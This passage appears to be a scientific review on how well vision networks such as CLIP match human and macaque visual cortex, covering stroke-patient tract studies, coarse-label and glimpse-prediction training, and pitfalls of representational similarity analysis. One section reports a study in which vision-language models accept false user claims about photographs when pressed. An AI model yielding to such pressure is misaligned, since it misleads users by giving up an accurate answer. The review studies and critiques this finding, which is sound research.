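A difference in pictures is a less likely explanation. Wen and colleagues don't name their recordings, but their co-authors Li and Bao also worked on *An Expanded Triple-N Dataset Reveals Hierarchical Dynamics and Cross-Species Correspondence*, which extends the Triple-N recordings to earlier visual areas. For the original *Triple-N Dataset*, five macaques viewed 1,000 NSD photographs. The dataset's documentation gives a viewing time of 150 milliseconds per image. If Wen and colleagues used these data, their pictures and viewing time were probably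 the same as Conwell's.

The monkey recordings would then be the larger difference. Triple-N covers more than 30,000 visually responsive units, compared with Conwell's 394 sites, and many of those units are in areas selective for faces, bodies, scenes or colour. A larger sample gives a better picture of IT, but drawing more heavily on particular areas can shift the average. The comparison method also matters, because Conwell and colleagues let a regression reweight each network's features, which can hide differences that a stricter comparison would reveal.

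Wen and colleagues found that CLIP's advantage in people was smaller for animate objects and absent in face-selective cortex. This doesn't fit well with the earlier NSD result, in which a CLIP-style network trained on the same photographs as the comparison network kept its advantage mainly in areas for bodies and faces. Conwell and colleagues' language model also made its clearest contribution in a body area. If language reshapes visual cortex, the studies should eventually agree on where, but they don't yet.

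Human responses in Wen and colleagues' study also reflected how objects can be used as tools. People use tools far more than macaques do, and captions often mention what people are doing with objects. CLIP's advantage for inanimate objects could therefore come from people's experience with tools, which captions happen to describe, rather than from an effect of language on vision.

### Damage to a connection with the language system

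Chen and colleagues accept that CLIP might match visual cortex because it captures relations that aren't specific to language, and cite the macaque findings in support. Their second study tries to address this possibility by testing whether CLIP's match depends on the brain's language system. If it does, damage to the connection between that system and visual cortex should weaken the match.

The study used scans of 33 stroke patients whose visual cortex had no major damage. The patients did the same colour judgement task as one of the healthy groups, with grey pictures of 14 fruits and vegetables.

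1. In healthy people, trace the nerve fibres that run between left high-level visual cortex and each of six language areas in the left hemisphere.
2. In each patient, measure the integrity of each of these tracts by its fractional anisotropy. This number is near 0 if water in the tissue spreads equally in all directions and near 1 if it moves along a single line, as it tends to do in intact fibres.
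3. Use RSA to measure how well CLIP, MoCo and a label-supervised ResNet each match the patient's visual cortex, holding the other networks constant to find what is specific to each.
4. Test whether a network's match varies with the integrity of the tract across patients, allowing for the total volume of damage.

The tract to the left angular gyrus, an area towards the back of the brain that helps to combine meanings, stood out. Lower integrity in this tract was associated with a weaker CLIP match (r = 0.409) and a stronger MoCo match (r = −0.505). The ResNet's match was not clearly related to the tract's integrity. Chen and colleagues conclude that when visual cortex is partly cut off from the language system, it depends more on visual structure and less on language.

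The opposite directions of the two effects help rule out the possibility that damage merely made the brain's responses noisier, which should have weakened both matches. But the two results are not independent. The dissimilarity matrices of CLIP and MoCo are correlated, so when each network's specific match is calculated with the other network held constant, noise that raises one match tends to lower the other.

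The right hemisphere served as a control. Its angular gyrus also combines information from different senses but is less specialised for language. The integrity of its connection to left visual cortex was not significantly related to the match of either CLIP (r = −0.115) or MoCo (r = 0.119). This counts against a general effect of stroke damage. The control is slightly weaker than it appears, though, because fewer patients had damage on the right. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studied the same patients, reports that 18 had damage only on the left, 11 only on the right and 4 on both sides.

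### How strong is the patient result?

Chen and colleagues tested six tracts and did not correct for the number of tests. The table gives their regressions, which predict each tract's integrity from the total volume of damage and the three networks' matches with left visual cortex. The standardised coefficients in the last two columns show how strongly each network's match is related to the tract's integrity when the other predictors are taken into account.

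| Tract from left visual cortex to | Variance explained | p-value | CLIP | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angular gyrus | 33% | 0.020 | 0.379 | −0.582 |
| Posterior middle temporal gyrus | 25% | 0.082 | 0.309 | −0.489 |
| Anterior temporal lobe | 21% | 0.154 | 0.308 | −0.468 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 15% | 0.303 | −0.034 | −0.271 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, orbital part | 15% | 0.303 | −0.099 | −0.218 |
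| Middle frontal gyrus | 4% | 0.886 | −0.046 | −0.127 |

If the six tests were independent and none of the tracts mattered, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.020 or lower would be about 11%. The tests overlap, so this figure is only a rough guide. The tracts to the two temporal areas show a similar pattern with slightly smaller coefficients. A chance result is therefore a little less likely, but the angular gyrus also seems less distinctive.

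The p-values for the correlations are one-tailed, so they count only results in the predicted direction and are half as large as two-tailed ones. Doubling CLIP's p-value of 0.010 gives 0.020, and multiplying by six to correct for testing six tracts gives 0.12, which is no longer significant. MoCo's correlation remains significant after the same corrections, with a p-value of about 0.02. The evidence that damage makes visual cortex more like an image-only network is therefore stronger than the evidence that damage makes it less like CLIP.

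A search of the whole brain's white matter, which did correct for the number of places tested, found that CLIP's match was related to white-matter integrity in three clusters, all in the left hemisphere. The clusters overlapped most with the tract to the angular gyrus. This makes it less likely that the result came from a lucky choice of tract, but the search used the same 33 patients, so it is not a replication.

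Chen and colleagues also repeated the patient analysis with CLIP and SimCLR networks trained on the same 15 million photographs. CLIP's specific match was still related to the tract between visual cortex on both sides and the left angular gyrus (r = 0.342, one-tailed p = 0.028). This result is the best answer to the objection about training data, but its two-tailed p-value would be just above 0.05. The correlation for the right angular gyrus was 0.177, and with 33 patients the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance.

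Liu and colleagues' analysis of the same patients makes the role of the angular gyrus harder to interpret. They measured how strongly visual cortex represented the typical colours of the 14 foods and related this to the tracts connecting it to the same six language areas. The tract to the anterior temporal lobe had the most robust effect, with a correlation of 0.56 that remained significant after correction, while the tract to the angular gyrus did not stand out. The anterior temporal lobe may supply facts such as colour, and the angular gyrus may supply relations between objects. The sample of 33 patients may also be too small to identify which of several neighbouring tracts matters.

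The comparison is observational. Strokes damage neighbouring tissue that shares a blood supply, so patients with a damaged tract probably differ from the others in other ways too. Controlling for the total volume of damage doesn't remove differences in its location. Patients with impaired language may also have done the colour task differently, for example by naming the foods less often, even though they answered almost as accurately as healthy people (90% against 92%).

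The scans may show that language influences activity in visual cortex, but they don't show that the patients saw anything differently. Chen and colleagues included only patients with intact object perception. Liu and colleagues found that the strength of the colour representation in visual cortex did not predict patients' scores on tests of object colour (a correlation of 0.11), although the integrity of the anterior temporal tract did (0.46).

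### A lifetime of language or a signal during viewing?

"Language shapes vision" can mean that years of using language permanently change visual cortex, or that the language system sends signals to visual cortex while a person looks at something. CLIP resembles only the first. Captions influence its image encoder during training, but the trained encoder processes a photograph without any text. If human visual cortex worked this way, cutting its connection to the language system in middle age should leave its representations largely unchanged.

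*The influence of language in higher-level visual cortex* (Woolnough and White, 2025) collects examples of both kinds of influence, mostly from reading. Scans of schoolchildren over several years showed that word-selective areas grow while limb-selective areas shrink, and that the two changes are linked. This change is lasting, but it need not come from language itself, because children also spend years looking at print.

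Language also influences the same part of the brain during viewing. When adults try to read a word, the word-selective area communicates more with a language area in the left frontal lobe. The two influences can develop at different times. By the end of their first year at school, fifteen children had word-selective areas that responded preferentially to text but did not yet respond more during a language task than during a colour task.

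The timing of responses to photographs may also differ between monkeys and people. In two of Conwell and colleagues' monkeys, the accuracy of the language models and the vision networks rose and fell together over half a second. In the EEG study by Rong and colleagues, predictions from text peaked about a quarter of a second after those from a vision network. People may have a later, language-related stage that monkeys lack. But EEG picks up activity from the whole brain, including areas that process meaning, whereas the monkeys' electrodes were all in IT. The fMRI signal is too slow to separate an early visual response from later feedback, so a human CLIP advantage in fMRI could come from either.

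Comparisons with macaques are also limited because adult humans and macaques differ in both evolution and upbringing. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference they found to evolution, but their comparison can't separate the effects of evolution from those of learning a language in childhood.

Chen and colleagues take their patient result as evidence against a purely lifelong effect, and this follows if the result is real. They suggest that visual cortex may normally exchange signals with the language system during viewing, or may have reorganised after losing the connection. The patients' strokes had happened between 3 months and 21 years earlier, which leaves plenty of time for reorganisation. Liu and colleagues' finding changed little when they allowed for the time since the stroke, but it concerns colour knowledge, not the match with CLIP.

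## Can a network come as close to people without captions?

Networks that never learned from captions can match people as closely as CLIP does, and on some measures more closely. One way is to train them on a few very broad categories, and another is to have them predict what the eye will land on next. Training on human judgements also works, but in the main example a caption-trained network supplied most of those judgements. Each result's relevance to the role of language depends on where the training signal came from.

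### Training on eight broad categories

Vision networks usually learn from fine distinctions. ImageNet's labels divide photographs into 1,000 classes, and SimCLR treats every photograph as its own class. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) instead trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into between 2 and 64 classes. They made most sets of classes automatically.

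1. Pass 1.26 million photographs through an existing network, such as CLIP or AlexNet, and scale each embedding to length 1.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the embeddings vary most.
3. Split the photographs at the median of the first direction to get two classes. Splitting them at the median of the second direction as well gives four, and *n* directions give 2ⁿ.
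4. Train a new network from random starting values to name each photograph's class.

If *b*ⱼ is 1 for a photograph above the median on direction *j* and 0 otherwise, its class number is

$$
y=\sum_{j=1}^{n}2^{\,n-j}\,b_j
$$

With three directions, a photograph above the median on only the first and third belongs to class 4 + 1 = 5. This class number is all the new network gets from the old one, at most three bits per photograph. CLIP's first direction separates natural things from manufactured ones, and its second runs from big cats to fruit on branches.

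The networks in the main comparison had the same AlexNet-style architecture, training photographs and settings, and differed only in their labels. Mehta and Bonner used RSA to compare them with people's THINGS judgements. Training on eight classes gave a clearly closer match than training on 1,000. The network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes also scored higher than ten ready-made networks, including two versions of CLIP, three generations of the self-supervised DINO and five ImageNet classifiers. However, Mehta and Bonner did not test whether this lead was statistically significant, and the ready-made networks also differ in training data and methods.

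They also did not test which number of classes works best. The number needed to beat 1,000-class training on the THINGS judgements depended on where the classes came from.

| Source of the classes | Language behind the source | Smallest number that beat 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | 2 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 2 |
| DINOv3 | None | 8 |
| WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns | Category names | 10 |
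| Three distinctions chosen by hand | Category names | 8 (the only number tried) |

The three hand-chosen distinctions were natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. The DINOv3 row matters most for the argument about captions, because DINOv3 learned from unlabelled images. Training on broad categories that a network found without any language produced a closer match than training on 1,000 human labels. But the categories have to reflect something about the content of the pictures. When Mehta and Bonner derived classes from raw pixels, the networks trained on them matched high-level visual cortex less well than an untrained network did.

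Mehta and Bonner compared the networks with the THINGS judgements without reweighting their features, which puts CLIP at a disadvantage. Muttenthaler and colleagues had found that CLIP agrees with these judgements much better after a linear probe reweights its features. Training on broad categories, by contrast, makes broad distinctions prominent, and those distinctions also dominate people's judgements when the objects range from gorillas to engines. The result therefore doesn't show that a network learns more from eight categories than from 400 million captions. CLIP might well agree better with people if both networks had a probe.

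It is also unclear how well the eight-class network handles finer distinctions. It matched people better than the 1,000-class network did for 82% of the objects, and its average score was higher in every large category. But each object's score covers its distances to all the other objects, so a network can score well on the gorilla by placing it far from engines and asparagus, even if it doesn't rank the other apes by similarity to the gorilla as people do. Mehta and Bonner accept that recognising particular kinds of objects needs further learning.

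In high-level visual cortex, the advantage was smaller. Under RSA, networks trained on as few as eight classes did as well as or better than those trained on 1,000, in both people and macaques. With encoding models, which reweight the features, networks trained on eight classes came close to the 1,000-class networks and matched them by 32 classes. The pattern also held for ResNet-50, a Vision Transformer and a newer convolutional network. Mehta and Bonner did not compare these networks with CLIP on brain data.

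Networks trained on CLIP-derived classes for only 10,000 photographs, ten from each ImageNet category, agreed with people's judgements better than a 1,000-class network trained on a million, so the number of photographs can't explain the gain. The method still needs a source network trained on far more images to supply the categories. Mehta and Bonner suggest that in the brain, such a coarse signal could come from reward or from feedback by areas such as the amygdala. Macaques have both, which would fit the finding that captions also predict their visual responses.

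### Predicting the next glimpse

People take in a scene through a series of eye movements, and what they see at one point helps predict what they will see next. For example, a beach usually has sky above it. In *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations*, Thorat, Doerig and colleagues tested whether a network could learn about scenes from such regularities.

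The researchers started with about 115,000 COCO photographs, none of them among the test pictures. They used DeepGaze III, a model that predicts where people look, to pick seven points in each photograph, starting at the centre. They cut out a small square around each point, about as wide as the area a person sees sharply, and passed it through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with SimCLR, which uses no labels. They kept the ResNet-50 fixed and trained a second network to predict the embedding of the next square from that of the current one. The loss was much like CLIP's, and the wrong answers were other squares from the same photograph and from different photographs.

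Some versions could retain information from earlier glimpses, and some received the direction and length of the next eye movement. The researchers then compared the trained networks' dissimilarity matrices with those of the eight NSD participants for 515 photographs. The table gives the share of variance in high-level ventral visual cortex that each network's best layer explained.

| Network | What it learned from | Variance explained |
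|---|---|---|
| Glimpse network with memory | Next glimpse | 0.23 |
| Glimpse network without memory | Next glimpse | 0.22 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | ImageNet labels | 0.19 |
| SigLIP 2, a later relative of CLIP | Captions | 0.17 |
| Caption control | Caption embeddings | 0.16 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 0.15 |
| Label control | COCO object labels | 0.14 |
| CLIP | Captions | 0.13 |

The two most informative rows are controls with the same architecture as the glimpse network with memory. Both received the same glimpses through the same SimCLR network, but one learned to output MPNet's caption embeddings and the other learned to output the objects in the scene. Training on captions gave a closer match to this region than training on object labels, as Doerig and colleagues had found, but training to predict the next glimpse gave a closer match than either. The caption control also explained no significant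 variance beyond what the glimpse network explained, so the structure it learned from captions that helped it match this region was also available from the pictures.

Thorat and colleagues think the shared structure mostly reflects which things occur together. This would also help explain why text-only language models match visual cortex, because text records many of the same co-occurrences. The glimpse network without memory supports this view. Its match with visual cortex reached 0.22 from a single glimpse at the centre of the picture, without information about where the eye would move next. Adding the eye movement improved the network's predictions but lowered the match to 0.16.

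The lead over captions depends partly on the starting network. With DINOv2 in place of SimCLR, the best glimpse network reached 0.15, no better than DINOv2 by itself. With a label-trained ResNet-50, it reached 0.18. Training the starting network along with the second one did not work, possibly because COCO's photographs are too few and too similar. Glimpse prediction has therefore improved an already trained network, but hasn't yet produced a good one from scratch.

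The human-like eye movements mattered too. Shuffling the order of the glimpses reduced the match with people by 0.013, choosing the points without regard to the picture lowered it by another 0.043, and spreading them evenly over the scene lowered it by a further 0.031. Together these reductions would bring the glimpse network down to about 0.14, slightly below the caption control, which kept the human-like glimpses. Where people look provides non-linguistic information about them that a network trained on plain photographs doesn't have.

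Among the other areas, the glimpse network beat the best ready-made network in parietal areas, tied with it in the lateral and intermediate visual areas, and did worse in early visual cortex. It matched every area better than the caption and label controls did. Even the best networks explained less than half of the variance that the participants shared.

### Training on human judgements

A more direct way to make a network resemble people is to train it on their judgements. But the 4.7 million THINGS choices cover only 1,854 objects, which is little material for retraining a large network. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used those choices to build a "teacher" network that could produce as many human-like judgements as they needed. They called the dataset of these judgements AligNet.

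1. Take SigLIP, a caption-trained network like CLIP, and fit a linear transformation of its embeddings to the THINGS choices. The fit uses the probability of each possible answer, estimated by VICE, so the teacher also learns how unsure people are. This raised SigLIP's odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%.
2. Group the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters by their transformed embeddings.
3. Draw ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
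4. For each triplet, compute the teacher's probability that each of the three pairs is the most similar.
5. Retrain other networks, the "students", to give the same probabilities.

If *p*ₖ is the teacher's probability for pair *k* and *q*ₖ the student's, training minimises

$$
L=\sum_{k=1}^{3}p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}+\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2^2
$$

averaged over triplets. Suppose the teacher gives the pairs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives each pair one third. The first term is then 0.30, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second term penalises the student's weights θ for moving away from their original values θ₀, so that the network keeps most of what it knew. The linear transformation that Muttenthaler and colleagues published in 2023 only reweights a finished network's output, whereas this procedure changes the network itself.

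To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people on ImageNet photographs. The table gives the range of accuracies across networks before and after retraining. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Photographs in the triplet | Before | After | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different broad categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
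| One category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The gain was largest for photographs from different broad categories, the kind of distinction that Mehta and Bonner's networks also learned best. The student networks agreed with the majority more often than individual people did. This doesn't make them more human than people, since a network can learn the typical answer and every person sometimes departs from it.

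Retraining also made the networks' uncertainty more like people's. People take longer over triplets they find hard. For triplets from different broad categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times was between −0.01 and 0.18 before retraining and between 0.48 and 0.51 afterward.

The results before retraining are already evidence that captions aren't necessary. DINOv2, which learned from images alone, did best on the broad triplets, and its predecessor DINOv1 did best on triplets from a single category. Both beat the caption-trained networks in the test. Two large multimodal chat models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly beat the better vision networks, but did worse than the retrained students.

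The gains from retraining are harder to interpret because the teacher, SigLIP, had learned from captions. DINOv2 reached 68.6% on the broad triplets after retraining. It never received a caption itself, but some of what it learned from SigLIP may have come from captions. The method probably does not need captions, though, since ViT-G/14, which had learned from labels alone, matched the THINGS choices almost as well as SigLIP when given a linear probe. Using a self-supervised network as the teacher would avoid labels too.

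The students also improved at ordinary computer vision tasks. When Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tested classification from a single labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. DINOv2's accuracy on one set of pet photographs rose to 2.7 times its earlier level. All the networks improved on tests where the new pictures show different subtypes of the training categories. They also gained up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify.

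These gains could come from the human judgements or from what SigLIP had already learned about pictures. Comparing students of the transformed SigLIP with students of the original would separate the two effects. The researchers warn against treating people as a perfect standard, since human judgement contains errors and contradictions that a technical system may be better off without.

### What a closer match improves

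Training on a different set of human judgements brings different gains. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) retrained CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and other networks on NIGHTS, a collection of 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images. The images in a triplet show roughly the same content but differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. People judged which of two images was more like the third, and the collection includes only triplets on which they all agreed. Retraining moved the image they chose closer to the third in the networks' representations and moved the other farther away.

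The retrained networks counted objects better in 35 of 36 comparisons, estimated depth better in 27 of 36, and divided pictures into labelled regions better in 16 of 20. They were also better at finding other pictures of the same object and at choosing helpful examples for a vision-language model.

But some networks lost accuracy. On Pascal VOC, a standard test of dividing pictures into regions, DINOv2's overlap with the correct regions fell from 0.686 to 0.635, while DINO's rose from 0.729 to 0.745. DINOv2's developers had used that dataset when assembling its training images, so retraining on other pictures may have reduced any advantage this gave it on the test. The conference version of the paper also reports that the networks became worse at classifying natural photographs.

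AligNet's students, by contrast, mostly became better at classification. The two sets of judgements probably explain much of the difference, though the training methods also differ. People judging THINGS objects mostly sort them by what they are, which helps a classifier. People judging NIGHTS images have to attend to arrangement and number because the content barely changes, and Sundaram and colleagues suspect that this is why counting improved so consistently. They also found that training on NIGHTS judgements helped more than training on judgements about small pixel-level changes or high-level meaning. A network therefore gains from the particular distinctions people were asked to make, and there is no reason to expect that becoming more human-like will improve it at everything.

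Two other papers find more specialised benefits. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that networks retrained on human judgements make it easier to work out from brain activity which picture a person saw. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares how easily people can understand the features inside different vision networks. Networks that agreed better with people's broad similarity judgements had more understandable features, but agreement about which parts of a picture matter was not significantly related to how understandable the features were (correlations of 0.14 to 0.30). The p-values imply that this second test covered only about six networks, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

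### Early visual cortex and manipulative prompts

A vision-language model may describe a picture correctly, then change its answer when a user insists on something false. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, asked whether models with more brain-like image encoders are less likely to do this. They tested 12 openly available models with 256 million to 10 billion parameters, all small by current standards.

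For the brain comparison, they used each model's image encoder to predict NSD responses. To measure resistance, they gave every model 6,400 false claims about COCO photographs, such as that a clearly visible dog was not there. If the model disagreed, they pressed harder in a second message. Depending on the model, it ended up accepting between 3.7% and 99.5% of the claims.

Models whose encoders predicted early visual cortex better accepted fewer false claims (r = −0.441). Shah and colleagues suggest that an encoder that represents edges and positions faithfully gives the model better visual information for checking the user's claims. The evidence is too weak to call the relationship reliable, as they do. A 95% bootstrap interval just excludes zero (−0.740 to −0.031), but a permutation test gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.071. They tested six brain regions, and neither the other five nor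 the visual system as a whole showed a significant correlation. The strongest result, for claims that an object is absent (r = −0.597, p = 0.040), was one of 30 combinations of region and type of claim. Chance alone would produce one or two such results, and this one is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Shah and colleagues also point out that the correlation stayed negative whichever model they left out, and they put the probability of this happening by chance below 0.001. That probability would be correct if the 12 correlations were independent, but any two of them share ten of their eleven models, so they are bound to be similar.

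Models with similar brain scores accepted very different shares of the false claims. Qwen2-VL-2B had the highest score for early visual cortex (0.362) and accepted 73.1% of the claims, while its successor Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored slightly lower (0.340) and accepted 8.5%. The two versions of SmolVLM both use a SigLIP encoder and have similar brain scores, yet the smaller accepted 98.6% and the larger 3.7%. Differences in how developers trained the language part of the model seem more likely to explain gaps this large than differences in brain score.

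Three models, two from one family and one from another, accepted exactly the same share of claims at the first attempt, 80.7%. Their answers may have depended more on the wording of the prompts, or on how the researchers' program sorted the replies, than on the pictures.

Even a strong correlation across hundreds of models would not show what causes it. An encoder that captures more detail could predict early visual cortex better and also make false claims easier to reject, even if similarity to the brain has no effect on rejecting them. Models from one family also share encoders and training data, so 12 models provide less evidence than 12 independent cases. Sundaram and colleagues and the AligNet researchers avoided much of this problem by comparing the same network before and after retraining.

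Shah and colleagues propose a similar experiment, in which they would retrain an image encoder to match responses in V1 to V3 and then repeat the prompts. The experiment would also need a second copy of the encoder, retrained for just as long on a different target, because any retraining might change how readily the model gives in.

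## What can a high similarity score hide?

A network can get a high score because it picks up the same features as the brain, or because it picks up different features that happen to vary with the brain's in the pictures the researchers chose. Even when the features are shared, the score may depend on a few prominent ones and miss others that matter just as much. Training every network on the same photographs would remove the effect of CLIP's larger training set, but it would not solve these problems. Defenders of the standard methods have reasonable replies to most of them, but those replies support more modest conclusions than many papers draw from the scores.

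### Different features, similar distances

A dissimilarity matrix records how far apart two pictures are, but not which property separates them. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) imagine one system that represents only how surfaces reflect light and another that represents only shape. Balloons and light bulbs are glossy and round, while dogs are neither, so both systems place balloons near light bulbs and far from dogs.

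A small calculation with invented ratings shows how strong this effect can be.

| Object | Gloss | Roundness |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 8 | 10 |
| Light bulb | 10 | 9 |
| Dog | 3 | 4 |
| Branch | 0 | 0 |
| Spoon | 10 | 3 |
| Ball of wool | 3 | 9 |

Suppose one system represents only gloss and another only roundness. For pictures of a balloon, a light bulb, a dog and a branch, the pairwise distances in the two systems have a Spearman correlation of 0.89. If a spoon replaces the light bulb and a ball of wool replaces the dog, the correlation falls to −0.14, although neither system has changed. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading agreement a "mimic effect" and the dependence on the choice of pictures a "modulation effect".

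They demonstrate both effects with two known functions. One measures the similarity of two points by the distance between them and the other by the angle between them, as seen from the origin:

$$
\kappa_1(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2},\qquad \kappa_2(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}
$$

The functions agree closely for two clusters of points centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1), because the clusters are far apart and also lie in different directions from the origin. Clusters centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8) are also 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction, so only the distance function separates them and the functions no longer agree.

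Dujmović and colleagues then produced the effect in image networks. They added a single pixel to every photograph in a ten-category collection, in a position that revealed the category, and trained networks on these photographs. The networks classified pictures perfectly with the pixel and little better than chance without it. In one version, they placed the pixels close together for categories that a normally trained network represented as similar. On pictures with the pixel, networks trained on this version matched the normal network about as well as two normal networks match each other.

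Dujmović and colleagues also showed this with brain data. They took 3,200 pictures that macaques had seen during recordings from inferior temporal cortex (IT) and added a small white patch to each, in a position related to the monkeys' responses. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched those responses as well as a network trained on ImageNet and the unaltered pictures. The score was much lower when the patches' positions were unrelated to the responses.

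Patches placed so conveniently may not occur in real photographs. For a comparison with human IT, the researchers therefore ignored the brain data and placed the pixels according to a simple hierarchy of categories. Pixels for animate things were close together and far from those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. The resulting network also matched human IT as well as a normally trained one did. Natural properties such as colour or texture could follow the same hierarchy, since two animals probably share more of them than an animal and a machine do.

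These experiments show that a network can score high without using any information about the objects, but they don't show that this is common. The monkeys and the people had seen the pictures without patches, so the misleading cue existed only in the networks' input. Dujmović and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether such confounds explain any published result.

They also fault the conclusions people draw from RSA rather than RSA itself. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* defends the method by pointing out that, after suitable correction for noise, the full distance matrix captures the information available to any linear readout. If two systems have the same matrix, a later stage of processing could therefore distinguish the same pictures equally well using either one. This is useful to know about a brain area, but it would also be true of the gloss system and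 the shape system if their matrices matched, so it doesn't identify which feature a system represents.

The best remedy is to choose pictures that separate the possible features. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024) calls for more RSA studies that manipulate images in this way. The picture of the cow-shaped mug separates appearance from category, because the object looks like a cow but is a mug. Even a large collection of ordinary photographs rarely separates features like this.

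### The features that vary most

Similarity scores give the most weight to whatever makes a system's activity vary most. In *Representation Biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is also what matters most to what the system computes. They trained small networks to give two answers about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy answer was the value of one particular digit. The hard answer was whether four other digits included an odd number of ones, so changing any of the four reversed it. The networks learned to give both answers perfectly, even for new lists.

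In the layer just before the output, the easy answer explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard answer about 5%. When the two answers are uncorrelated, they contribute to the average squared Euclidean distance in the same proportions. The easy answer therefore contributes about ten times as much as the hard one, although the task requires both equally.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) was misleading about these networks. A network that computed both answers looked very similar to one that computed only the easy answer and very different from one that computed only the hard answer. In another test, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs.

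Part of this bias arises because networks learn simple features earlier, and features learned earlier take up more of the variance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard answer first, the gap narrowed. Networks can also compute a hard feature through different intermediate steps, which leave different patterns of activity, so two networks can give identical answers without having similar representations.

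In vision, whether an image shows an animal or a vehicle may be an easy feature, while who is chasing whom may be a hard one. If captions taught CLIP about such relations, its RSA score might hardly change. Captions may therefore have taught the network something even though the matched comparisons show no clear gain. The same bias could also make networks look more alike than they are. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this may be why such different architectures match the brain about equally well, since almost any training produces the simplest features.

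Changing the distance measure won't necessarily remove the bias, which also appeared with cosine distance. A measure that ignored variance completely would give noise as much weight as real features. Lampinen and colleagues recommend studying a system's behaviour as fully as possible, because behaviour can show that a system uses a feature that barely appears in its activity.

The paper partly defends the standard analyses. Its networks did use the easy feature, and the networks that looked alike did share one of their two computations. The score was misleading only if someone took it as a complete description. The paper mentions similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers, but whether natural systems such as brains have them is an open question. It cites research that found thousands of dimensions in human visual responses, many carrying little variance, so the same problem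 could arise there.

### Predicting the network from the brain

An encoding model tests whether a network's features are enough to predict the brain's responses, so a network can score highly even if it also has features that the brain lacks. Suppose a network has four uncorrelated features with equal variance, and a brain area represents only two of them. The network could predict the area's responses perfectly, but those responses could explain only half of the variance in the network's features.

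Muzellec and Kar (2026), whose study Mineault describes, tried to predict a network's units from neural activity and found this harder than predicting neurons from the network. They concluded that networks have "biologically inaccessible" dimensions, which nothing in the neural activity predicts. Chen and Bonner similarly found with fMRI that most of the network dimensions they tested were hard to predict from brain activity.

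Part of such an asymmetry could come from the recordings. Electrodes reach only a tiny share of the neurons in an area, while researchers can read every unit of a network. Neural activity is also noisy, and noise in the predictors weakens a regression. Even an exact copy of IT would be hard to predict from a few hundred recorded neurons, so the brain may have a counterpart to a unit that the recordings don't predict.

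A difference between networks is more informative, because poor recordings would affect all of them. Muzellec and Kar found that neural activity predicted adversarially trained networks better than ordinary ones. Adversarial training exposes a network to images with small changes designed to fool it, which discourages it from relying on fragile details. Mineault suggests that ordinary networks are less constrained than brains and pick up many such details. That could leave them with a few dimensions they share with the brain and many of their own.

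Whether the extra dimensions matter depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to predict how IT will respond to a photograph can ignore them, but a network full of features that IT lacks is a poor model of what IT computes. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) argues that a model can both predict brain responses well and be mechanistically accurate, and offers its method of comparison as proof by example. It also uses the method to find new evidence in favour of topographical networks as models of the visual system. However, good predictions alone don't show that a network would pass this stricter comparison.

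### Images made to control a neuron

Hundreds of networks predict responses in high-level visual cortex about equally well. If they do so with different features, an image that changes only one network's features should reveal the difference. Prince, Wang and colleagues turned this idea into an experiment on macaques. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, gives the design for five animals and ten networks:

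1. Record from neurons in V3, V4 or the front part of IT while the monkeys view about 1,000 natural images.
2. Overnight, use ridge regression to fit encoding models from each network. For each recording channel, choose the layer that predicts best.
3. Have each encoding model alter ten starting images. For each one it makes 11 versions, which it predicts will produce 11 different levels of activity, from below the natural range to above it.
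4. Show the altered images to the monkeys in a second session, and compare the neurons' responses with the predictions.

The networks were AlexNet, ResNets and Vision Transformers, including adversarially trained versions. All except AlexNet predicted the neurons' responses to natural images about equally well, but the images they produced differed greatly. Only images from the adversarially trained ResNet and Vision Transformer consistently changed the neurons' activity as intended. On some channels, the correlation between intended and measured activity was above 0.8.

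The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports as its main finding that leading models appeared equally good at predicting brain activity but differed when used to generate images that would set a neuron's firing rate.

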